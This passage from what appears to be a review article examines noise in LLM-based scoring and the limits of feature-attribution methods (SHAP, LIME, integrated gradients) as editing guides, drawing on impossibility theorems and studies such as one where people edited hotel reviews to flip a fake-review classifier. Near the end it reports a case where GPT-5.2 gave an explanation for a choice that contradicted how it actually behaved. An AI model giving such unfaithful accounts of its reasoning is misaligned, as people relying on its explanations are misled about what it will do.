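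Other systems' scores vary less between runs. In the *iRULER* study, GPT-4.1 scored 640 student essays five times at temperature 0, and the standard deviation for an essay was 1.7 points out of 100. Precise criteria seem to help. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash marked 435 geometry exams four times against 28 yes-or-no criteria, and 49% of students got the same total in every run. Consistency also depends on the model. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) used a scale from 0 to 4 and found that scores matched exactly between runs 72% of the time for a DeepSeek model but only 36% of the time for a GPT model, although the typical difference was a quarter of a point.

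Variation of this size can hide a small improvement. Suppose an edit improves a draft by 2 points, and each scoring has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2, so the better draft will get the lower score about one time in three. If the standard deviation per scoring is instead *iRULER*'s 1.7 points, this will happen about one time in five. Even with the 3-point standard deviation, if the tool scored each draft ten times and compared the averages, the better draft would get the lower average only about 7% of the time.

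In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5, wrote projects and revised them twice after feedback from a grader. When the same grader scored the same final submission three times, the scores differed by almost 4 points out of 100 on average. In the last round of revision, 35 of the 147 projects lost points. But 51% of all score changes in that round, up or down, were within the grader's own noise, so some of the 35 had probably not got worse. The share of changes within the noise ranged from 29% with GPT-6 Sol as grader to 76% with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

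Asking a judge which of two drafts is better doesn't remove the noise. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 29 such choices, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a choice went against the majority. These choices were hard because both answers usually deserved about 9 out of 10, but two drafts that differ by one word are likely to be at least as close. On average, a choice had to be repeated 11 times before the majority verdict had a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports more variation on a set of questions called MT-Bench. Its most consistent judge there, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

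#### Edits that keep the meaning

If a judge responds only to meaning, rewording a text should not change its score, apart from this noise. *SLS-Bench* (2026) found that current judges come close to this. When a model rephrased 90 reference summaries of computer incidents, the judges GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6 gave the rephrased versions 0.99 out of 1 on average. Summaries that kept most of the wording but changed the meaning got 0.17. However, these judges had a reference to check the content against. A judge that rates a message on how motivating or well written it is doesn't have one, and wording is part of what it should assess.

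Smaller judges can miss even large changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B pairs of medical answers, one written to meet a criterion and the other to violate it. The verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, though some of the answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. A writer using a judge like this one could improve a text and see no gain in its score.

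Evidence on essays is harder to interpret. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on student essays with marks from 1 to 6. After harmless changes to the essays, the judges gave the expected mark an average of 60% of the time for paraphrasing and 35% for changes to the blank lines between paragraphs. Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting affects judges more than paraphrasing does. But exact copies of the essays got the expected mark only 37.5% of the time, and each test used ten essays. The apparent effect of the blank lines could therefore be ordinary variation between runs, at least for essays.

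An edit may also lower the score for no reason a reader can see, by changing how the text splits into tokens. A common word is often a single token, while a rare or misspelt one may split into several. In the averaging example above, adding a word worth 1 to a text worth 3 lowered the score to 2. If an unusual spelling split that word into three tokens, each worth 1, the score would be (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.5, half a point lower, even though the meaning would be the same.

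Typos affect some judges. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), random errors flipped between 10.9% and 12.4% of the verdicts of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and fragility varied roughly ninefold across judges. Tokenisation is a plausible explanation, but the judge may also have responded to the errors themselves, as a human marker might.

#### A standard that moves

A score can also fall because the standard behind it has changed. The diversity score in Wang and colleagues' tool depended on what other people had already submitted. Language models used as judges also change when companies update them. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1000 and compared older versions with newer ones. All five version changes shifted the marks for the same essays, by as much as 133 points. Repeated scoring would not have corrected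 this, because a version can score consistently and still be harsher than the one before it. Re-marking a fixed set of 20 essays under each version was enough to detect four of the five shifts.

The examples in a judge's instructions are also part of the standard it marks by. When Yeadon and colleagues added five essays with known human marks to the prompt, the judges' average mark moved close to the human average and their marks became less spread out. Their rankings of the essays came no closer to the human markers' rankings.

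Even a fixed standard can produce bad advice if its target is the typical good text. Nilforoshan and Wu criticise an earlier feedback method that compares a text with a collection of good ones and recommends moving any unusual feature towards the average. But an exceptionally good text is also unusual. If good reviews average 200 words, the method would recommend shortening an excellent 400-word review, which could make it worse.

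A writer can check whether the standard has changed by scoring the old draft again. Suppose the old draft scored 40 on Monday and the revised one scores 38 on Tuesday. If the old draft scores 35 on Tuesday, the edit raised the score by 3 points and the change in the standard lowered it by 5.

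## Can any attribution method guarantee the right direction?

Every method described so far can point a writer the wrong way on some text, and two mathematical results from 2022 limit how far a better formula could fix this. The first is that, for flexible models, attributions from SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods may be no better on their own than a coin toss for telling whether raising a feature will raise the score. (A feature here is any number that the model receives, such as a person's income or the length of a text.) The second applies to all attribution methods. For some models, any method that always points towards a change that works must sometimes give very different advice for nearly identical inputs.

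### Completeness and linearity

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that people often cite in their favour. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the score and an average score:

a_1 + … + a_n = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The baseline is the set of inputs the method compares against, usually the training data for SHAP and a single blank input for integrated gradients.

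Linearity applies when the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature:

f(x) = f_1(x_1) + … + f_n(x_n)

A linear method then gives feature i the same attribution it would get if f_i were the whole model, even if the functions are curved.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The deletion test is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. In the "daily walk" example it gave −4 and −6, which sum to −10, although the two edits together had raised the score by 4. The theorem does not cover plain gradients or LIME either.

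Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a statistical test between two hypotheses about the model, for example that the score rises as a feature increases slightly from its current value, or that it falls. The user sees the attributions and uses a rule, which may involve chance, to choose a hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst-case probabilities, so the rule has to work for every model that fits the hypothesis.

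Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 50% on both measures. Someone who always answers "it rises" gets 100% specificity and 0% sensitivity. Guessing always produces a total of 100%, and the theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear method can beat that:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem requires a baseline that includes values some distance from the current one. It also requires a class of models that can combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line segments further away. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

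### Three models with the same attribution

One feature is enough to show why this happens. Suppose a tool measures the warmth of a message on a scale from 0 to 4 and bases the score on that alone. The writer's message has a warmth of 3, and the baseline is spread evenly over the scale. Here are three possible models, each of which follows a straight line between the points shown:

| Warmth | 0 | 2 | 3 (the message) | 4 | Average score |
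|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Model B | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Model C | 10 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 50 |

The message scores 60 under all three models, and the average is always 50. With only one feature, any complete method must give that feature an attribution of 60 − 50 = +10. But a warmer message would score higher under A, the same under B and lower under C. A writer who knows only the score and the +10 can't tell which of these will happen.

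Two models with the same local behaviour can also have different attributions. Suppose model A gave 70 instead of 30 to a message with no warmth, while its scores for a warmth of 2 or more stayed the same. The average would rise to 60 and the attribution would drop to 0, but making the message warmer would still raise its score by 10 points.

The general proof works the same way. We can choose any behaviour near the present value, then tilt the line further from that value until the average produces the attribution we want. With several features, we add up one such curve for each, and linearity lets us adjust them separately. These counterexamples therefore contain no interactions. They work because the attribution compares the input with distant ones, while the user is asking about nearby ones. Kumar and colleagues' curve showed this for one Shapley value, and the theorem extends it to every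 input and every method that is complete and linear.

A worst case can be very rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often attributions have the wrong sign for a simple family of curves, a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, the attribution had the opposite sign to the slope more than a quarter of the time for the baselines they considered. This suggests the problem is less rare than a worst case might imply, but the figure depends on their choice of curves, and the rate for real models may be higher or lower.

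### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested networks trained in the ordinary way. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit applications and the age of shellfish, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and picked 20 test examples. They moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded which direction gave the higher average score. Then they checked whether the attributions could predict this direction and, separately, whether the score responded much to the feature at all.

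SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which are simpler, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many slightly altered copies of the input. On the images, every method performed close to random guessing.

These results show that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail on normal networks as well as on specially built ones. The results are less useful for estimating how often word-level advice fails, because none of the datasets contained text. The image test was also hard because each feature was a single pixel, which rarely matters much to a classifier.

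### Why correct advice sometimes has to jump

An attribution method can always point in the right direction if it searches for a change that works and reports that change. But Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that for some models such a method can't also be robust, meaning that it can't always give similar explanations for similar inputs.

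Recourse means being able to change an automated decision by changing something about yourself or your application. Suppose that a user with input x can reach any input y within a distance δ and wants to gain at least τ points. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever some reachable y achieves this,

attribution at x = α × (y − x), for some such y and some α > 0

This requirement is lenient. If several directions would work, the method can return any of them, and if none would work, it can return anything. The length of the step doesn't matter.

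Fokkema and colleagues call an attribution method robust if its attributions change continuously with the input, so that people in nearly the same position get nearly the same advice. They prove that for almost any way of defining the user's goal, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

The main example is f(x) = x². Suppose the user can change x by at most 2 and wants to raise the score by at least 1. Moving left works from any position up to 0.75, because going from 0.75 to −1.25 raises the score from 0.5625 to 1.5625. By symmetry, moving right works from −0.75 or anywhere above it. To point the right way, the attribution must be negative below −0.75, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.75, where only moving right works. If it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, where the user could succeed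 by moving either way but the attribution doesn't indicate a direction.

Van Erven had a similar problem when a Dutch railway website rejected his photograph and he couldn't work out why. Fokkema and colleagues built a version of this problem in which the score is the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. If the two are equally bright, making the background either lighter or darker raises the score. For one such picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel an attribution of zero, SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative value, and one version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive one. None of this would have helped him, because changing every pixel by the same amount doesn't change the contrast.

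A method that finds the nearest successful change has the opposite problem. Its advice is correct but can reverse between two people in almost the same place. Suppose a classifier rejects everything inside a circle. Someone just left of the centre should go left, and someone just right of it should go right.

Fokkema and colleagues discuss several ways around the theorem. The most promising is probably to return a set of directions instead of one. In the x² example, the set would contain both "left" and "right" near zero, but only "right" once the user moved past 0.75, so the advice would never reverse all at once. Another option is to describe the input differently. For example, "increase the contrast" is good advice for every rejected photograph, even though "darken the background" is not.

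A third option is to use a model simple enough to avoid the conflict. The conflict doesn't arise if the class the user wants to get into is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted inputs passes only through accepted inputs. Each input then has a single nearest accepted input, which moves continuously as the user's input changes. A linear classifier meets this condition, but adding one squared feature can break it. If a tool can't provide both working advice and robustness, Fokkema and colleagues would put working advice first. That seems right for writing too, since most writers would rather have advice that changes between drafts than advice that lowers the score.

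### From numbers to words

Fokkema and colleagues' theorem doesn't strictly apply to word edits, because texts are discrete and there is no continuous path between them along which advice could pass through zero. A weaker form of the conflict remains, because two drafts that differ by one synonym may need opposite edits, and a tool that gives both the same advice will be wrong about one of them.

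Bilodeau and colleagues also assume continuous features, but they note that the same proof would work for discrete features with more than a few possible values. A position in a sentence can hold thousands of different words, so the proof should apply to it too.

Even without the theorem, there is little reason to expect an attribution to predict the effect of replacing a word. All the methods described so far remove, blank out or fade in the words of the current draft, so they normally give no information about a new word such as "simply". An attribution can predict a replacement's effect only if the model responds to the new word much as it does to a blank, or if the user knows something else about the model.

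The effects of deletions are easier to predict because a word is either present or absent, so the score can't follow a curve like model C's. Interactions can still give an attribution the wrong sign, as they did for the Shapley value of "every day". The deletion test avoids that error for single words, and its result is exact on a model that always gives the same text the same score.

Even words that look unimportant are worth testing. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, removed single words from the reasoning of Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-3 models and checked whether the most likely next word changed. In one case, removing "and" cut the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, which made "significant" the most likely next word at 12.1%. The models were then asked whether removing the words that had changed the prediction would change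 it. They wrongly answered no for between 10.7% and 79.7% of these words, depending on the model and the set of questions. Human annotators reviewed a sample of 150 words for which one model had wrongly answered no, and judged 87% of them superfluous to the reasoning. The experiment tested next-word predictions, not scores for a piece of writing, but it suggests that neither a reader's intuition nor the model's own opinion can replace the test.

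### How many queries does a direct answer take?

Bilodeau and colleagues' positive result is that a user who has a well-defined question can answer it by running the model on enough altered inputs. Their example is whether the score ever rises by at least ε when a feature increases by up to δ. They assume a limit L on how fast the score can change. The test scores n random inputs within the range and answers yes if any of them beats the original score. It never gives a false alarm, and their formula for the probability of detecting a real effect is

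sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each query has a 40% chance of finding the effect, so five queries find it 92% of the time. If ten features can change together, the chance per query falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, and it takes roughly 20,000 queries to have about a 90% chance of finding the effect. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no way of choosing queries can do much better in the worst case.

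The formula can underestimate the number of queries needed because it assumes that the largest effect lies well inside the range. If the effect peaks at the edge, a random input's chance of finding it is halved for each feature. The counts then rise to 11 queries for one feature and about 22 million for ten.

L has no useful equivalent for words, because the score of one replacement puts no firm limit on the score of another. But a writer usually has a narrower question, such as whether to replace "wanted" with "desirable". If the old score is known and the model is consistent, one query can answer it, and some tools test each edit this way before suggesting it. Trying 50 replacements for each word of a 20-word message takes 1,000 queries. Trying every pair of those replacements takes another 475,000, so direct testing can't cover every combination of edits either. If the model's scores vary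 between runs, each version needs several queries.

### How simple does the model have to be?

The theorems leave open whether attributions are useful for models that are not completely flexible. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, updated November 2026) addresses this question. It starts with all the models that the user considers possible and that give the right score for the current input. An explanation is informative if it restricts what those models could predict for other inputs.

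If the user knows that the model is a straight line, the score and slope at one point determine the score everywhere else. But if the line may have tiny wiggles, too small to matter to the score, the slope at one point may belong to a wiggle and can't be used to predict the score elsewhere. The slope becomes informative again if there are limits on how steep the model is and how quickly its slope can change. Similarly, SHAP is informative if there is a limit on the number of successive splits in a decision tree, which reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no splits, but not otherwise.

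The same reasoning applies to counterfactual examples. If a model is sufficiently complex, knowing one altered input that gets a different label gives the user no information about any other input. This fits the experience of P13, who could not use the projected score for "desirable" to predict the score for "desired". Günther and colleagues suggest also telling users how stable the model or the explanation is, which could make the explanation informative. Their proofs are for tables of numbers, though, and nobody has established how large the fluctuations are in a language model that scores text.

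*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. The core argument is four lines long and has been checked in the proof assistant Lean. As a remedy, the paper proposes averaging over many models, which is of little use to a writer who has to satisfy one particular model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that every method depends on assumptions, such as the choice of baseline, and that anyone who publishes a heatmap should report those assumptions with it.

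### Measurements on language models

Real language models are not arbitrary functions, so it takes experiments to find out how well attributions work on them. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) hid random sets of words and compared the model's actual output with the output the attributions predicted. They measured the match with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SHAP scored below 0 in those tests. A linear model fitted directly to the outputs did better, but stopped improving as it got more data. Allowing for interactions improved the predictions by about 15% to 25% on average.

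The texts in these experiments often had hundreds of words, and each test hid about half of them. The attributions might be more accurate when a writer changes only one word. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that hiding words can also make a text incoherent and unlike anything in the model's training data. The experiments also used small models: DistilBERT (a reduced version of BERT) and Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters.

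*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of replacing a word. Its attributions compare the current word with a weighted average over all its possible replacements. In most of the paper's tests, these attributions predicted the model's behaviour about as well as LIME and gradient methods, or better. But the tests used only seven prompts, and the largest model had 1.7 billion parameters. The average also doesn't show the writer which replacements would help.

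Two studies from October 2026 compare attributions with effects measured inside the model. One of them, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026), tests GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, using features that are patterns in the network's internal activity, not words. The study changed these features one at a time and measured how far each change shifted the model's output between "wonderful" and "awful". SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method largely agreed with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80). Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and their correlations with the direction of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. Agreement between several methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. The low correlations may partly reflect the study's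 design, because the attributions explained a small classifier that took the internal features as input, while the effects were measured in GPT-2 itself.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited some sentences, either adding a clause that expressed a sentiment or deleting the only word that did. They tested whether the attributions could identify the internal features that the edit had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attributions scored 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions.

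In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) got better results with newer models. They trained a small module to alter a model's internal activity so that it would respond as if someone had added a suggestion to the prompt or removed one. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each alteration contributed, then undid some alterations one at a time to measure their real effects. The median rank correlation between the estimates and the measured effects was 0.58 for a Gemma 4 model and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model. The size of the alteration alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so the attributions added something. Each correlation covered only ten alterations, five of them chosen because their attributions were the largest, and none was a wording change that a writer could make.

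## Do highlighted words help people predict or change a model's output?

Highlights have rarely helped people predict what a model will do with a new text, but they have sometimes helped people change a model's output, at least while the highlights were on the screen.

Most of the evidence comes from simulation tests, in which people, or models used in their place, receive explanations and then try to predict a model's output. Arora and colleagues added an editing task, so their experiment is the closest of these to a writer revising a highlighted draft.

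### Editing hotel reviews

Arora and colleagues recruited 173 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into seven groups of about 25. Each person worked through 30 hotel reviews in about 90 minutes. For each review, they first guessed whether the classifier would label it genuine or fake. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence and, if possible, change the label. The edits had to preserve what the review said about the stay, so people could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not add a complaint about the staff.

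Everyone could see the score update a few seconds after each edit. Twenty of the reviews were for training, and five of the seven groups also saw highlights on these. The other ten were test reviews without highlights, one after every two training reviews. The training results measure how well people edited with highlights, and the test results measure what they had learned about the classifier.

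The groups predicted BERT's label correctly between 53% and 61% of the time, only slightly better than tossing a coin, and no explanation reliably improved their predictions. The groups differed more in how well they edited. The table shows how often people got BERT to switch its label, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The linear imitation is a simpler model that Arora and colleagues trained to copy BERT's labels.

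| Explanation during training | Labels switched in training | Labels switched at test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% (11.6–18.8) | 12.4% (7.6–18.1) |
| LIME | 14.4% (10.5–19.5) | 7.7% (4.4–11.3) |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% (19.4–28.0) | 13.6% (8.2–19.3) |
| Highlights from the linear imitation | 32.2% (27.1–37.3) | 21.3% (15.7–27.4) |
| The same highlights and a list of cue words | 40.6% (32.0–49.6) | 31.6% (23.2–40.8) |

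LIME didn't help even while people could see it. At test, the LIME group did worse than the group with no explanation, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Integrated gradients did help during training, while they were visible. Arora and colleagues estimate the gain at 8.8 percentage points (0.6 to 16.9), or about one extra switched label for every 11 reviews. The gain had almost disappeared by the test. However, a writing tool normally leaves its highlights on the screen, so the training result is more relevant to it. The gain was modest, but it came on top of a live score that everyone had. In Wang and colleagues' study, however, highlights added no clear gain in quality over scores alone.

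People paid attention to the highlights. Arora and colleagues counted the edits to the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words in each review, which would get about 20% of the edits if people chose words at random. These words received 67% of first substitutions and 57% of first deletions with LIME, and 51% and 48% with integrated gradients. People might have edited some of these words without the highlights, but probably not that many. The shares across all edits were lower, between 32% and 49% for these two methods, perhaps because people tried the highlighted words first and then looked elsewhere.

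So LIME's highlights attracted the most first edits but helped the least. Editing the words it highlighted also lowered BERT's confidence less than editing those highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear imitation.

### Why a rough guide to the whole model worked better

To build the imitation, Arora and colleagues downloaded about 13,700 more hotel reviews, ran BERT on them and trained a linear model to reproduce its labels. The two models gave the same label to 88.2% of those reviews. The imitation gives a word the same weight in every review, and the highlights showed these weights. One group also saw a list of the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each label.

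This explanation describes a different model from BERT, one that ignores all the interactions BERT has learned and gets roughly one label in eight wrong. People who had seen these highlights and the list still switched more labels at test than people with no explanation, by 18.7 percentage points (interval 10.8 to 26.6).

One likely reason is that the list included words that were not in the review, and LIME and integrated gradients give no information about such words. In an invented example, the imitation gives "husband" a weight of +0.9 towards "fake" and "bathroom" a weight of −0.7. Someone who knows both weights can predict that replacing "husband" with "bathroom" will lower the evidence for "fake" by 1.6, although the prediction may be wrong for BERT. People did use the list this way, and about 18% of their insertions at test contained a cue word even though the list was no longer on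 the screen.

Fixed weights are also easier to learn. A word's attribution from LIME can be large in one review and close to zero in the next, and someone who sees 20 reviews has little chance of working out why. The imitation gives a word the same weight in every review, so people can learn it through repetition.

A third possibility is that a word's typical effect is a better guide to a new text than its exact effect in an old one. A local explanation describes one text, and every edit changes that text. A weight fitted to thousands of reviews averages over many contexts, so after a few edits it may describe the current text better than attributions for the original do. This can't fully explain the results in training, where the highlights updated after each edit, but it could matter at test.

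It is hard to say how much the highlights and the list each contributed. People switched more labels at test with the imitation's highlights alone than with no explanation, but the estimated gain of 7.3 points has an interval from −0.8 to 15.4. The list therefore probably accounted for much of the effect of showing both. Nobody saw the list without the highlights, or a list of words that LIME or integrated gradients had picked out across many reviews, and either might have worked just as well.

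Highlights alone also taught people little about the logistic regression classifier, even though they were an accurate and general explanation, based on the classifier's own word weights rather than an imitation of it. The highlights raised the share of switched labels in training from 8.2% to 36.7%, but at test the share was 16.0%, against 15.0% for people who had seen no explanation. People who had seen highlights did lower the classifier's confidence more at test, by an average of 8.9 points instead of 5.9, but the evidence for this difference is weak. The paper's text gives the significance level as 5%, while its table gives only 10%.

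A list of cue words will also be less useful for some models than for others. A linear model could reproduce most of BERT's judgements about fake reviews, apparently because those judgements were close to additive. A score that depends on an argument's coherence would probably be much harder to reproduce. Even when the linear model and the original model agree on the labels of whole reviews, they may disagree on what a small edit will do.

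### Predicting a detector

LIME did even worse in a test of detectors, which are classifiers that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, recruited 36 students with a background in computer science, 27 of whom had never worked with explanation methods. The texts were 50- to 150-word answers to questions, written by people or ChatGPT. Two of the three detectors were versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and the third used a very small language model.

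The students first looked at some of a detector's decisions without explanations and predicted its decisions on a second set of texts. Then they saw explanations for the first set and predicted the decisions on the second set again. Each student saw explanations from either LIME, SHAP or Anchor. Anchor gives a rule such as "if the text contains this word, the detector will usually label it 'machine'".

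| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after | p-value | "I understand why" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 0.006 | 3.60 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 0.551 | 3.06 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.000 | 2.57 |

The last column paraphrases a question about whether the explanation helped the student understand the detector's decision. Students also rated LIME highest for showing how the detector works and for being likely to help with the second round of predictions, but it made those predictions worse. A company that chose among these methods by asking users which one was helpful would have chosen LIME.

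No group repeated the task without explanations, so practice may have affected all three results. But practice doesn't explain why only the LIME group got clearly worse. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the length of the explanations may have mattered, because LIME showed only the ten most influential words while SHAP gave a number for every word. Their experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effects of other differences between the methods.

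The highlights were also poor. Schoenegger and colleagues ran a detector on texts that combined sentences by people and by ChatGPT, then checked whether the word with the highest attribution came from the source the detector had named. It did 69.2% of the time with SHAP but only 54.6% with LIME, slightly below the 56.5% for random attributions. LIME also gave quite different attributions when run again on the same text. Students who looked for a pattern in its highlights may therefore have learned a false one.

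But better attributions were not enough either. SHAP did best in most of the automatic checks, yet the students who saw it made only slightly better predictions, and that gain could be chance. Knowing which words mattered in one text may not reveal much about the next, especially when the clues are small differences in style. Few people have a theory of what makes a detector flag a text, whereas most know roughly what a positive film review sounds like.

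### Would the model's own explanation help more?

Large language models can generate explanations of their own answers in sentences, which might avoid some of the limits of highlights. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this by having 28 volunteers, and also language models, predict GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question after the question was changed. Some changes were small, controlled edits, such as replacing a key word with a synonym or a broader term, or replacing "all" with "some".

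The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to the original question and guessed its answer to the new one. They then guessed again after also seeing GPT-4's explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct guesses in 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. On the questions with a replaced key word, accuracy rose from 76% to 80%, but each round had only 100 such guesses.

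Some people gave up a correct guess after reading a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the new question. Others found that the explanation left out the condition that had changed, much as P13's projection for "desirable" didn't cover "desired".

The language models gained far more from the same kinds of explanation. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker of two models and 15 for the stronger. On questions that people also answered, the model's guess matched the person's only about 60% of the time, which is not much better than chance with two possible answers. Results from models may therefore not apply to people, or vice versa.

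### When models do the predicting

Testing people is slow and expensive, so several other simulation tests from 2026 used only language models as predictors. We can learn more from them about what an explanation contains than about what a person would do with it.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of word-level attributions with written explanations. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to a second question on the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

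| What GPT-5-mini read | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with the highest attribution | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Sentence with the highest attribution | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and its top word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Attributions rewritten as fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's reason, given after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

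The word with the highest attribution was essentially useless for predicting the model's output, and adding it to the best sentence was associated with a smaller gain than the sentence alone. Putting the attributions into fluent prose didn't make them useful. Step-by-step reasoning helped most. When GPT-5-mini used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' outputs, the gain still averaged 18.2 points, so much of the benefit came from information about the passage and the task, and a smaller part was specific to Llama.

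The test used new questions, so it doesn't show whether the attributions would have predicted the effect of changing a word in the passage. It does suggest that readers can generalise very little from a word without its context.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, got more encouraging results for written explanations. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to classify people or situations from short descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other language models then predicted the answer for a similar case that differed in at most two features. With the original model's explanation, their accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. To allow for the different starting points, Mayne and colleagues also calculated

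share of possible gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a rise from 70% to 79% would be 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The actual shares ranged from 11% to 37%.

An explanation from a different model that had given the same answer worked nearly as well. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 family, where the share fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. As with Llama's reasoning, another model could supply most of the useful information. This fits with the success of the linear imitation, which had access only to BERT's labels.

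But after about 6% to 15% of explanations, all five predictors were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should hit four men or swerve into four women. It chose not to swerve and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, so anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted the wrong choice.

#### Predicting the direction of a change

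None of the tests so far required predicting which way a number would move. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but with a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use, not one that scores text. They changed the three inputs with the largest SHAP values and asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 whether the forecast would go up, go down or stay within 5%. The two language models were right 53.3% of the time when given the SHAP values and 57.9% when also given a written account of those values, a difference that could be due to chance.

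The forecast went up in 28 of the 60 cases, so always answering "up" would have been right 46.7% of the time without any explanation. Both results look respectable only when compared with a weaker baseline, random guessing among three answers, which would be right a third of the time. The experiment also had no condition without SHAP values, so it can't show that they helped.

In another of their five tasks, the predictors judged how large the forecast's error was. A written account of the right forecast raised their accuracy from 45.0% to 47.9%, and an account of a completely different forecast raised it to 45.8%. Neither increase was significant. In a third task, the inputs had been altered to make the forecast unreliable. The predictors noticed this in 30% of cases without the written account but only 15% with it.

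#### Edits to a prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, came closer to testing edits to a text. They looked for odd behaviour in a model's responses, edited the prompt, and sampled new responses to see whether the behaviour changed. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

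Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Access to any of three tools that read the model's internal activity did not improve its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools often picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they rarely connected the two. One tool describes internal activity in ordinary sentences, but when an edit did change the behaviour, its descriptions included the causal link only 0.6% of the time. Highlights also fail to show how part of a prompt affects the behaviour.

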